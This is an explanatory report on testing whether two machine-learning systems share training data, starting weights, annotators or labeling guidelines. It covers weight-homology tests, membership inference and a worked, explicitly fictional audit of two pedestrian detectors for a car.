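An assessor who has both channels' training data can search it for copies. The simplest method is to hash every file, which finds only unaltered copies. Bandy and Vincent did something similar by grouping books with the same file name and comparing their contents. The copies were identical for all but five of the duplicated books. One of the five had 30 lines that differed between versions, and another had a version that broke off after 28 words. Hashing would have counted these versions as different books.

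Images change even more often, since people resize and compress them. A perceptual hash is designed to stay nearly the same when an image is resized or compressed. In one common version, software shrinks the image to a gray grid nine pixels wide and eight pixels high, then records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbor on the right. This gives 64 yes-or-no answers. The software lists two images as possible copies if they differ in no more than, say, 10 answers.

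The limit of 10 is a compromise, because a lower limit gives fewer false matches but misses more altered copies. If the answers were random, two unrelated images would come this close about once in 100 million pairs. Two datasets of 100,000 images each form 10 billion pairs, so the assessor should expect about 100 false matches. Real images produce more, especially if they all show the same kind of thing, like chest X-rays. Any reasonable limit can miss mirrored or heavily cropped images. For example, the perceptual hash of a DukeMTMC-ReID image cropped to a single person would probably not match the hash of the original campus scene.

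For text, software can count how many short word sequences occur in both datasets. Some overlap is normal even without copying. For *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues collected passages that were not in the training data of OLMo 2, an openly documented language model. On average, about 5% of the 13-token sequences in these passages still appeared somewhere in that data (a token is a word or part of a word).

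Searching for copies can't reveal that two datasets contain different photographs of the same scene. Two cars might drive down the same street a minute apart and film the same parked van hiding the same pedestrian. Detectors trained on the two datasets could then learn from the same hard case, even though the images' hashes would be quite different.

This kind of search doesn't reveal shared labelers or guidelines either, but the labels may contain a clue. An assessor could check how much of a pedestrian has to be visible in each dataset to get a box. If both datasets have almost no boxes for pedestrians who are less than 20% visible, but many above that level, the two teams may have used the same guideline. They may also have chosen the same round number independently, so the assessor would have to ask them. If two datasets contain copies of the same image, identical labeling mistakes are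 much stronger evidence that somebody copied the labels too.

### Testing whether two models had separate starts

Many developers won't share their training data, but some publish their models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that use weights to check whether two models began from separate random starting points. If they did not, one may be a modified copy of the other, or both may descend from a third model.

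The tests rely on the fact that the order of the units in a network's layers is arbitrary. Before training, every unit has random weights, and shuffling the units doesn't change what the network computes. So if two models had separate starts, there is no reason why unit 1 in one model should resemble unit 1 in the other. If one model is a fine-tuned copy, unit 1 should still resemble unit 1 more than any other unit. The basic test has four steps:

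1. Compare the weights of every unit in a layer of the first model with those of every unit in the same layer of the second. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in exactly the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.
2. Pair up the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units. If there are h units and π(i) is the partner of unit i, this is

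   r = 1 − 6 · Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

The correlation r equals 1 if every unit's partner has the same position, and it is usually close to 0 if the pairing is random. The test converts each layer's r into a p-value, the chance of a correlation at least this high if the models had separate starts, and then combines the p-values from all layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs. The p-values were practically zero for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, which its developers made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used in Llama 2's original training.

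Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat the basic test by shuffling the units after training. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that works despite shuffling and can compare models with different architectures. It can also locate the shared parts. For example, it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

These tests don't detect shared training data, and Zhu and colleagues did not intend them to. The tests treat only the starting weights as random, so two models count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four tests at each of four points during training. The p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.93,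 about what chance would produce, so the two models would pass as independent.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes a similar experiment with four small models, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed had clearly matching weights despite being trained on different datasets. Models with different seeds had no significant match, whether or not they shared a dataset. Finding no match in this kind of test therefore rules out common starting weights but gives no further support to a claim of independence.

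Ruling out common starting weights is still useful, because the "pretrained model" field in a model's record is often empty. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. The paper's tool compares a small sample of a model's weights with samples from 37 well-known base models. In a test with 15 models and 8 possible parents, it identified the correct parent for all 13 models that had one, with no false positives among the other 107 model-parent pairs.

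A merged model is made by averaging the weights of several others, and the tool can estimate the proportions by regression. This works because a sample of the merged weights is approximately the same average of the parents' samples. For one merged model, the estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions. But if the tool finds no match, the model could still descend from a base model that isn't among the 37.

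*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) also separated related from unrelated models perfectly in its main tests, even after various attempts to disguise the relationship. It too counts a model as unrelated if it only learned to imitate another's outputs, though such a "student" could easily inherit its teacher's mistakes. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no analysis of weights can detect this kind of imitation.

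Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake their tool could make, so they set its thresholds to avoid one, even if that means missing some real connections. This is sensible for copyright disputes. An assessor of an independence claim has the opposite priority, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a missed connection could leave a car with two detectors that miss the same people. The assessor should therefore pay attention to scores well below the accusation threshold.

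### Comparing what models write

Two models' outputs can contain signs of shared data that their weights do not. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a score for how much more similar two models' outputs are than is normal for unrelated models. Its test cases were models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Pythia models scored about 0.43 with one another. GPT-NeoX-20B, a separate project by the same organization, also scored 0.43 with Pythia, as did RWKV-4-Pile, which has a completely different architecture. Cerebras-GPT, from a different company with a different training recipe, scored 0.35. For comparison, the score between Pythia and Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 throughout Pythia's training.

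This is the most direct evidence here that a common dataset can be detected without records. But these models shared almost all their training data, and a smaller overlap would presumably be much harder to detect. Like correlated errors, a high score also can't show whether the models trained on the same text or merely similar text.

Researchers who want to know whether one model is a copy of another tend to distrust comparisons of the models' outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that one such test wrongly classified two Pythia models as related, although they came from separate training runs, one on the Pile and the other on a version without duplicates. The same result would be useful to an assessor looking for shared data, because both models were trained on text from the Pile.

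### Membership inference

An assessor may want to know whether channel B used a particular dataset, such as a public collection that channel A used. Membership inference is an attempt to work out from a model's behavior whether a given item was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced it as a privacy attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Models often make more confident predictions on items they have trained on, so Shokri and colleagues trained a second model to recognize the difference.

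With large language models, the difference is usually small because the model trains on most documents only a few times. Shi and colleagues compared 18 methods on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, using training items carefully matched with similar items the model hadn't trained on. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a random training item gets a higher score than a random unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The best methods reached only 0.68. One of them, among the simplest, compares how well the model predicts a text with how well ordinary compression software shrinks it.

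Carefully selected math problems were also much easier to detect than other data. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups, the AUC of some methods changed by up to 0.42, because the methods responded to differences in style or subject. An assessor who tests old news articles against recent ones could easily measure the age of the articles instead.

Membership inference works better when developers have fine-tuned a model on a small dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) looks at the words a model predicts wrongly and checks whether the model still gave the right word an unusually high probability. On the small model GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, this method detected 66.3% of training items while wrongly flagging 1% of unused ones. The previous best method detected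 17.5%.

To see how strong such evidence is, suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an item was in the training data, and uses a threshold that flags 1% of unused items. The second row is a rough estimate that assumes the scores of used and unused items follow bell curves of equal width.

| Case | Training items flagged | Chance the item was used, if flagged | Chance the item was used, if not flagged |
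|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 66% | 99% | 25% |
| OLMo 2, best method (AUC 0.68) | 5% | 83% | 49% |

A positive result would be fairly convincing in both cases. A negative result lowers the probability to 25% in the first case and barely changes it in the second.

Even the positive results depend on knowing the false positive rate, which is the chance that the model would have behaved this way if it had not trained on the item. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can know this rate for a large commercial model. Measuring it would mean training the model many times without the item, which is far too expensive and requires the rest of the training data.

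Researchers have tried to estimate the rate by using other items that the model can't have seen, and Zhang and colleagues criticize each approach:

- Items published after the model's training differ from older ones in subject and style.
- Items from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike, but the developer may have stopped collecting that kind of data much earlier. The test then says little about older items.
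- An author could compare a published text with unpublished drafts. But publication affects what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list. A model that had never trained on the books would still find "Harry Potter" more familiar than the rejected names, because of all the reviews and fan sites.

Zhang and colleagues also describe three methods that they consider sound. One is to show that the model can reproduce a long passage of the text. The other two require the owner to prepare the data before anyone trains on it, by adding either a hidden statistical pattern (a watermark) or a random string (a canary). To test for a canary, the owner ranks all the strings that could have been chosen by how well the model predicts them. If the canary was chosen from N equally likely strings, the chance that a model not trained on the data would rank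 it in the top k is at most k/N. Treating a rank in the top 10 out of 1,000 as evidence of training therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 1%.

The developers of channel A could put canaries (random strings) in their data to test later whether that data had reached channel B. But B's developers might filter out the strings as junk, or B might not memorize them, so a failed canary test doesn't show that B never used the data.

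An assessor usually needs weaker evidence than a court would. The developer bears the burden of proving independence, so an assessor who reasonably suspects a shared dataset has enough reason to ask for better evidence. Some false positives are also informative. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these attacks often mistake close neighbors of training items for the items themselves. That error would be serious in court, but an assessor would want to know that a detector had trained on the next frame of a video, even if it hadn't trained on the frame being tested.

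### Dataset inference

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many items in a suspect dataset. It compares their combined scores with those of items the model has never seen. If the suspect items score as significantly more familiar, the model probably trained on that dataset. The unseen items have to come from the same distribution as the suspect ones, or the test may detect some other difference. Since such items are often hard to find, *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating them with another language model.

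*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested both versions and a third method, CoDeC. In CoDeC, the tester checks whether showing a model one example from a dataset helps it predict another. If it doesn't help, the model may have been trained on the dataset. Across 25 models, only 201 of 335 results were correct.

The errors differ a lot between methods. In the first experiment, Zarzecki and colleagues used four Pythia models and four parts of the Pile. Each part has a training portion and a test portion that the models never saw, which makes 16 cases of each kind:

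| Method | Training portions detected | Unseen portions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference with real unseen items | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Dataset inference with generated items | 0 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

CoDeC flagged everything, so its perfect detection rate is uninformative. The version with generated items missed every training portion, largely because 2,000 documents were too few to generate realistic text. With nearly all the data, it got 23 out of 32 correct, up from 12.

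Dataset inference with real unseen items did well in this experiment because the two portions came from one source. It did worse on OLMo 2, where Zarzecki and colleagues used the official test questions of three benchmarks as the unseen items. OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of only one of the three benchmarks, but the method flagged all of them, probably because the training and test questions of the other two differ in style or difficulty. With medical models, the method instead missed one of the two training datasets in every model.

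Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace transparent records. *idSCD* (2026), which introduces another method for identifying training datasets from a model's weights, likewise recommends treating the results as statistical evidence, not definitive proof.

### Checking a claimed training record

A developer may have a training record that the assessor has no reason to trust. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed ways to check such a record against the model, which they call proof of training data. The developer gives a trusted verifier the data in the order of training, the code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Repeating the whole training run would cost far too much, so the verifier uses cheaper checks:

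- Rerun a few segments between checkpoints and see whether the weights come out nearly the same. (They never match perfectly, because computer hardware adds small random differences.)
- Test what each checkpoint has memorized. Choi and colleagues found that a model predicts the data it has just trained on unusually well, and that the effect then fades. If a checkpoint doesn't show it for the data in the record, something is wrong.
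- Require the developer to calculate the random seed from a hash of the entire dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so nobody can choose them to fit a false story.

When the verifier samples 1% of the data, the memorization and seed checks add about 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting the compute needed to rerun segments. In experiments with GPT-2, the checks detected several kinds of forgery, such as joining the records of two training runs.

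The seed requirement is especially useful for an independence claim, since a model that provably started from random weights can't have started from an undeclared pretrained model. Rerunning segments can also support a completeness statement. If an honest developer forgot to list a dataset, rerunning a segment that used it will produce different weights from the original run.

But small additions are hard to find. The memorization check doesn't help, because the verifier can't test data that isn't in the record. If the developer used extra data in only one of GPT-2's 18 training segments and the verifier reruns three at random, the chance of picking the right one is 17%. If the extra data was in half of the segments, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 90%. A large addition to a single segment causes a visible jump in the weights, so the verifier knows where to look, but Choi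 and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data in a few segments would go undetected. A few thousand images of wheelchairs from the other channel's dataset might well be a small enough addition to be missed.

The developer also has to have kept the checkpoints and trained in the required way. Models that already exist without such records can't be checked like this. Three papers from 2026 describe other schemes with the same limitation:

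- *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that makes later changes to the record detectable. The ledger shows that nobody altered the record, but not that the training happened as recorded.
- *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reviews zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about confidential data without revealing it. In one system, ZkAudit, the developer first commits to a dataset and proves that the model came from it. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data. They could, for instance, ask how many documents also occur in another channel's dataset.
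- *Training Witnesses* (2026) notes that some formal proofs of training have been restricted to tiny models, and proposes a cheaper method that checks random samples of the training process. It is also meant to prove that a model did not train on particular data, whereas statistical methods can usually show only that it did.

An independence claim needs proof that particular data was not used, and two developers could each provide this proof for the other's dataset. They would still have to decide what counts as the same data, because a cropped or relabeled copy is a different file. The proof would also cover only material used in training. A labeling guideline affects every label in a dataset without being part of it, so the developers could prove that their systems had no training file in common even if both datasets were labeled under the same guideline.

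## A worked audit of two pedestrian detectors

Two detectors can depend on the same guideline, annotators or labeling tool even if they share no training files. The following audit shows how an assessor could discover this. The audit is fictional, including its companies, datasets and test results, but most of its problems have counterparts in the real labeling industry.

A carmaker plans to put two pedestrian detectors in a car, which will brake if either one detects a person. Detector A uses cameras, detector B uses lidar, and they come from different suppliers. A misses 0.4% of people and B misses 0.3%. The carmaker multiplies these rates and claims the pair misses 1.2 people in 100,000. An assessor has to decide whether the car's safety case may rely on that figure.

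### The first comparison

Each supplier hands over a data bill of materials with these entries:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Avenue 7, Crosswalks 2.0 (a public dataset) | Boulevard 3 |
| Labeling company | Arden | Brook |
| Labeling guideline | Pedestrian Manual 4.2 | Road User Rules 1.3 |
| Pretrained model | None, trained from random weights | None, trained from random weights |

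No name appears in both columns. Comparing the training files wouldn't reveal anything either, because A learned from photographs and B from lidar points.

Different names on two labeling contracts are weak evidence that different people did the work. *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* (Schmidt 2019) studied companies that label images for self-driving cars. The newer, specialized companies were a "black box" to their clients, and they could save money by passing some of the work to outsourcing firms in developing countries. By the end of 2018, about three quarters of the workers on two rival platforms, Spare5 and Hive Work, were Venezuelans, and job seekers moved between the two. Schmidt had also hoped to find out which carmakers used which platforms, but the platforms had signed strict nondisclosure agreements.

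More recent figures suggest that large AI developers often share labeling companies. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, used public sources to identify 30 companies that do such work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Amazon apparently uses 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft use 15 each. These numbers add up to 48, so at least nine of the 30 companies must work for more than one of the three. Carmakers may share labeling companies too. An undated sales page from the labeling company Scale AI, *Training Data for Autonomous Driving*, displays the names of General Motors, Toyota and Honda, apparently as customers.

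Neither bill of materials states whether its record of the labeling work is complete, so the assessor treats everything upstream of Arden and Brook as unknown and starts asking about it.

### Following every link back

The assessor's search has five steps:

1. Start a list for each detector with the items in its bill of materials.
2. For each item, ask whoever made it what went into it, including data, people, instructions, tools and models. Also ask whether the answer is complete.
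3. Identify each new item by something more reliable than its name, such as a file's hash or a company's registration number.
4. Compare the two lists. Any item on both is a common ancestor, and so is everything upstream of it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every path ends at a common ancestor, at an original source such as a supplier's own recordings, or at a question that nobody can answer.

This produces the following lineage graph (leaving out the recordings and other items that turned out not to matter):

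| Item | What went into it | Where the assessor found the link |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | Avenue 7, Crosswalks 2.0 | Supplier's training log |
| Avenue 7 | Arden's labeling, Pedestrian Manual 4.2 | Labeling contract |
| Arden's labeling | Work by Corrie, a subcontractor | Corrie's invoices |
| Pedestrian Manual 4.2 | Pedestrian Manual 1.0 | Version history |
| Detector B | Boulevard 3 | Supplier's training log |
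| Boulevard 3 | Brook's labeling, Road User Rules 1.3, QuickBox 2.1 (a labeling tool) | Brook's delivery report |
| Brook's labeling | Work by Corrie | Corrie's invoices |
| Road User Rules 1.3 | Pedestrian Manual 1.0 | Version history |
| QuickBox 2.1 | DraftNet 5, a vision model | Release notes |
| DraftNet 5 | "ped-base-2", the same file as Crosswalks 2.0 | Toolmaker's training log and a hash |

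After one round of questions, Corrie and Pedestrian Manual 1.0 are on both detectors' lists. Crosswalks 2.0 is on both after two more rounds. Under ISO 26262, all three would be candidate coupling factors.

Corrie labeled the night scenes in Avenue 7 and about a third of Boulevard 3. Neither supplier knew this, because each had a contract only with its own labeling company. Corrie gives every annotator a code, and 41 codes appear in both jobs.

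The guidelines have a common origin because A's supplier published version 1.0 of its manual at a conference, and B's supplier adapted it. The two current versions have little wording in common, but the first entry in the version history of the Road User Rules credits the manual. The assessor compares version 1.0 with both current guidelines, rule by rule, and finds nine of its 31 rules in both. One of them prohibits drawing boxes around seated people. A's supplier meant this to exclude drivers and bus passengers, but it also excludes wheelchair users and children in strollers.

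The labeling tool connects the detectors through a model, DraftNet. The cars that recorded Boulevard 3 also carried a camera. DraftNet found people in the camera images, QuickBox projected its boxes onto the lidar points, and Brook's annotators corrected the result. DraftNet had learned from Crosswalks, and A learned directly from the same pictures. Crosswalks has hardly any pictures of people under umbrellas because its makers filmed in dry weather. Scale AI, a real company, describes a similar labeling process on an undated sales page, in which its own model labels driving scenes and people then review the labels.

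The toolmaker had renamed Crosswalks but left the file unchanged, so the two hashes matched. If the toolmaker had removed even one image, the assessor would have had to compare individual images using perceptual hashes. *MONET* (2026) reports that this method removed 1.94 million duplicates between the sources of a large image collection. In a manual check of 5,000 pairs of medical images, *Dataset Collections* found that the method's matches were usually correct but that it missed many copies.

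The search depended on 14 links. If each link independently had a 90% chance of being on record, the assessor would find at least one of the three common ancestors 84% of the time, but all three only 23% of the time. The assessor should therefore keep searching after finding the first one.

### The records to request

An assessor who plans a search like this should ask for six kinds of record:

| Record | Who usually holds it | What the assessor may conclude if it is missing |
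|---|---|---|
| Identifier, version and hash of every dataset | Suppliers and toolmakers | Datasets with different names may be the same |
| Subcontractors for each batch of labels | Labeling companies | Any other labeling company may have done some of the work |
| A code for the annotator behind each label | Whoever pays the annotators | Channels with a labeling company in common may also share annotators, but nobody can count them or check their labels |
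| Every version of the guideline, and which batch followed which version | Suppliers and labeling companies | Long identical passages show a common origin, but different wording doesn't rule one out |
| Version of every labeling tool, any model inside it, and that model's training data | Labeling companies and toolmakers | A model of unknown origin may have drafted the labels |
| A completeness statement for each list | Whoever made the list | The search found no common ancestor, but there may still be one |

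Corrie's annotator codes are useful only because each person keeps the same code for every client. If Corrie issued new codes for each job, no code would appear in more than one job, even if the same people did all the work. The current guideline is also not enough evidence if the annotators labeled half the dataset under an older version.

Suppliers could keep much of this in a document that an existing method requires. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage process for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. AMLAS includes a "data generation log", in which developers record how they collected and processed their data and the reasons for their decisions. The log would be a natural place to list subcontractors, guideline versions and labeling tools. But AMLAS covers one component at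 a time, so the suppliers of A and B could both follow it fully without anyone comparing their logs.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade how independent an AI auditor is from the AI system it audits. One of their three scales runs from 0 to 3 and covers shared technical components such as models, training data and tools. If either side withholds the origin of its components, the grade on this scale can't exceed 1, because "unknown is not independent". This strict rule for missing records also makes sense for two detectors.

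They also want every important record to state what it covers, what it leaves out and why, and whether whoever made it finished collecting the data. In their example, a company recorded the contents of public web addresses with a tool that stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes for 74 of them. A hash of such a file is valid, but it covers only the part that the tool read.

The assessor finds the same problem at Corrie. The first list of annotator codes has exactly 1,048,576 rows, the maximum for an Excel spreadsheet. The full list is longer, and 12 of the 41 shared codes appear only in the rows missing from the first list.

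### What a test of 100,000 people can show

The carmaker might ask why it can't skip the records and count how often both detectors miss the same person. The assessor arranges this test with new recordings of 100,000 different people. A company with no connection to Arden, Brook or Corrie labels the recordings under a new guideline. A misses 400 people and B misses 300. If the detectors were independent, the expected number of people missed by both would be 400 × 300 / 100,000 = 1.2.

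Suppose first that they never miss the same person. If the true joint miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no joint misses among n people is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For 100,000 people, the bound is 3 in 100,000, which is above the carmaker's claim of 1.2 in 100,000. A perfect result would therefore still be compatible with a coincident-failure ratio of 2.5.

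Lowering the bound to 1.2 in 100,000 would require a test with 250,000 people and no joint misses. But if the true rate is exactly 1.2 in 100,000, a test of that size has a 95% chance of producing at least one joint miss, so the carmaker would probably fail even though its claim was correct.

The calculation also assumes 100,000 different people. If the test instead had 5,000 people in 20 video frames each, and a detector that missed someone in one frame usually missed them in the others, the bound would be closer to 3 in 5,000, or 60 in 100,000.

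In the fictional test, 60 people are missed by both detectors. The carmaker claimed that the pair would miss 1.2, so the coincident-failure ratio is 60 / 1.2 = 50, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38 to 64. A second detector is still useful, since B alone misses 300 people.

The assessor has two people recheck all 640 cases in which at least one detector missed somebody, because labels contain errors. The specialist labeling companies in Schmidt's study guaranteed at least 99% accuracy, which would allow up to 1,000 wrong labels in a test of this size. Rechecking the misses removes those caused by wrong labels, but it doesn't find people whom the annotators overlooked, so the assessor also has a sample of the recordings labeled a second time.

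The total of 60 doesn't show what went wrong. The lineage graph suggests where to look, and the assessor sorts the results accordingly:

| Group | People in the test | A missed | B missed | Both missed, if independent within the group | Both missed, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seated people | 500 | 75 | 60 | 9 | 38 |
| People under umbrellas | 2,000 | 60 | 50 | 1.5 | 13 |
| Everyone else | 97,500 | 265 | 190 | 0.5 | 9 |

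Seated people make up 0.5% of the test but 63% of the joint misses. Without the guideline's version history, the assessor would have had little reason to count them separately. The carmaker's usual test labels would also have hidden the problem. Its annotators follow Pedestrian Manual 4.2, so they would not have drawn boxes around the seated people, and the test would have shown 22 joint misses instead of 60.

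The table doesn't prove that the shared guideline caused the 38 joint misses. Seated people are lower than standing ones, and parked cars hide them more easily, so any two detectors might have trouble with them. The suppliers could find out more by adding the missing boxes to their training data, retraining both detectors and repeating the test. If joint misses of seated people fell sharply, the guideline was probably the main cause.

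Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering that gives a rough idea of how much the suppliers could gain. It assumes that a common cause makes both systems fail with probability γ, and that they otherwise fail independently. If the remaining failure rates are a and b, then

P(both fail) = γ + (1 − γ) · a · b

The test results give a γ of about 59 in 100,000, or 15% of A's misses and 20% of B's. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, the expected share for electronic systems of different designs is only about 0.5% to 5%. In this model, adding a third detector with the same common causes could never bring the joint rate below 59 in 100,000, but adding one with a different history could.

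Under the model, two systems with nothing in common are independent, but in practice some people are hard for any system to detect. The suppliers could therefore eliminate at most 59 by removing common ancestors, and the real improvement would probably be smaller.

### The claim that the evidence supports

The assessor rejects the independence claim, but the carmaker can still make a weaker claim about the two detectors. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments, sponsored by Dstl, the British defense laboratory. An argument in their format starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and supports each of these with evidence. It should also include "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim.

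They give the example of five independent sensors that are each right 90% of the time, so that a majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. To claim such independence, developers would need evidence that identifies possible sources of systematic errors, and arguments for why those errors don't occur. The carmaker can't provide this, since the assessor has found three such sources and at least one probably did cause errors. Another remedy that Bloomfield and colleagues list is to justify a certain level of dependence and take it into account. The assessor does this with the measured joint miss rate. For 60 observed joint misses, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 75, so the claim becomes:

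> On roads and in weather like those in the test, detector A (release 5.1) and detector B (release 2.3) both miss at most 75 in 100,000 people, with 95% confidence.

Four smaller claims support it:

- The test is independent of the detectors' development. The evidence is the contract with the new labeling company, its guideline, and a complete list of its annotators. (Paterson and colleagues likewise call it crucial that developers have no part in collecting or managing the verification data.)
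- Both detectors missed 60 of 100,000 different people. The evidence is the test results and the recheck of all 640 misses.
- The assessor followed every known input of both detectors. The evidence is the lineage graph, with its completeness statements and unanswered questions.
- The test included the people whom the common ancestors were most likely to affect. The evidence is the number of seated people and people under umbrellas.

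The argument also needs a list of remaining doubts. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes a method that keeps such doubts separate from the main argument. It sorts them by whether they concern the context of a claim, the evidence, or the inference from one to the other. For this audit, the list could look like this:

| Doubt | Concerns | What the assessor did | What remains |
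|---|---|---|---|
| Some roads may have more seated people than the test | Context | Calculated the effect | If they made up 2% of pedestrians, the pair would miss about 174 in 100,000 |
| Brook may have used other subcontractors | Evidence | Obtained a complete list from Brook, which names only Corrie | Freelancers may have worked for both Arden and Brook |
| The 41 shared annotators may have the same habits | Evidence | Checked 1,000 of their labels and found no common errors | A common error in fewer than 0.3% of labels could have gone unnoticed |
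| The detectors may change | Inference | Limited the claim to two releases | Every retrained version needs a new test |

The calculation about roads with more seated people is the most serious of these, because the claim would be false near a hospital where 2% of pedestrians use wheelchairs. The carmaker could exclude such places from the claim, but it would be better to correct the guidelines and retrain the detectors. If both suppliers adopted the corrected rule, it would be a new common ancestor. That would be fine as long as the rule was right, because both detectors would then miss fewer people.

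The templates include the example claim that sensor failures "have been observed to be independent with 90% confidence". Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples speculative, and this one is too strong for a test of this kind. Such a test can show that the coincident-failure ratio is probably below some number, such as 2.5, but not that it is exactly 1.

### Objections about cost

Suppliers may object that all this is expensive. Labeling the test is probably not the main cost. Schmidt reports that in mid-2018 Scale AI charged one dollar for nine annotations in an image if the client ordered 10,000 images. At that price, drawing boxes around 100,000 people would have cost about $11,000. Recording 100,000 different people, including enough wheelchair users and people with umbrellas, would cost much more.

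Many of the records already exist for other reasons. Companies keep invoices for their accountants, and version control software stores old guidelines automatically. Finding these records years later takes the most effort, so suppliers should collect them during the work, as with Data Cards.

An assessor can also save money by asking for the most useful records first. A guideline affects every label in a dataset, and comparing the version histories of two guidelines may take only a day. Annotator codes are worth requesting only if the two channels might share annotators.

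### Trade secrets and outside auditors

Suppliers may not want a competitor to see their guidelines or learn who labels their data. The simplest solution is for an outside auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement with both suppliers, read both sets of records and report only the common ancestors.

Outsiders have inspected labeling companies before. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions, assessed the labeling company HITL, which changed some of its policies and practices as a result. According to Silva, Fairwork's researchers use documents and interviews with workers and managers, and have assessed four of the 30 companies on her list. They examine pay and contracts, not guidelines or shared annotators, but a similar visit could cover those too.

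An auditor can see only what the companies are obliged to show. Corrie has no contract with either supplier, so it could refuse an audit. Each supplier should therefore require its labeling company to allow audits and to put the same requirement in any subcontract. An auditor paid by the carmaker also has a reason to be lenient. Ghanem and Al-Bander give such an auditor 2 out of 3 for independence and reserve the top grade for one appointed and paid by a third party, such as a regulator.

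Suppliers who don't want anyone to read their records unless necessary can use escrow instead. Each supplier deposits its records with a neutral company, which releases them to an assessor only under agreed conditions, such as after an accident or during a dispute about the independence claim. The records also stay available if a supplier goes bankrupt. If the supplier publishes a hash of the deposit, any later change can be detected.

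But escrow by itself doesn't support an independence claim before the car goes on sale, because nobody has compared the records yet. A sealed deposit may also be incomplete or unreadable, so somebody should at least check when it arrives that all six kinds of record are there and that the files open.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

Annotators have a right to privacy, so Arden and Brook may not be allowed to exchange their names. The two could still settle the doubt about freelancers with private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding what two lists have in common without revealing the rest.

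*Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) explains the idea with lists that contain one number each. Suppose that Arden's only annotator has tax number x and Brook's has tax number y:

1. Arden encrypts x and sends it to Brook, which can't decrypt it.
2. The encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Brook subtracts y, multiplies the result by a secret random number r (not zero), and sends it back.
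3. Arden decrypts the result, which is r · (x − y). If it is zero, the annotators are the same person. Otherwise it is a random-looking number from which Arden can't work out y.

Practical methods for comparing lists privately can handle many entries, and some reveal only how many match. Arden and Brook could learn that they have, say, six freelancers in common without learning which six. This is safer than exchanging hashes of the tax numbers, because anyone who has the hashes could hash every possible tax number and look for matches.

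The method can't force anyone to use an honest list. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest participant can add guesses to its list to learn which ones are on the other side's list. A participant can also leave entries out, as a supplier might do to hide the unauthorized source of a component. The paper's solution ties each participant to a fixed list through a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which any change to an entry changes the hash at the top. This makes later changes detectable, with some overhead. But if Brook left some of its freelancers off the list from the beginning, the hashes would all be correct and wouldn't reveal the omission. To check for this, an auditor could compare the length of the list with the number of people on Brook's payroll.

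Ordinary private set intersection also needs exact matches. If a freelancer registered with Arden and Brook under different email addresses, the method would count two people. Versions that allow approximate matches are still limited. *xDup* (2026), which is about finding people registered with more than one humanitarian organization, estimates that describing each person will take more than 50 numbers. The running time of one leading method more than doubles with each additional number, so it would be far too slow with 50.

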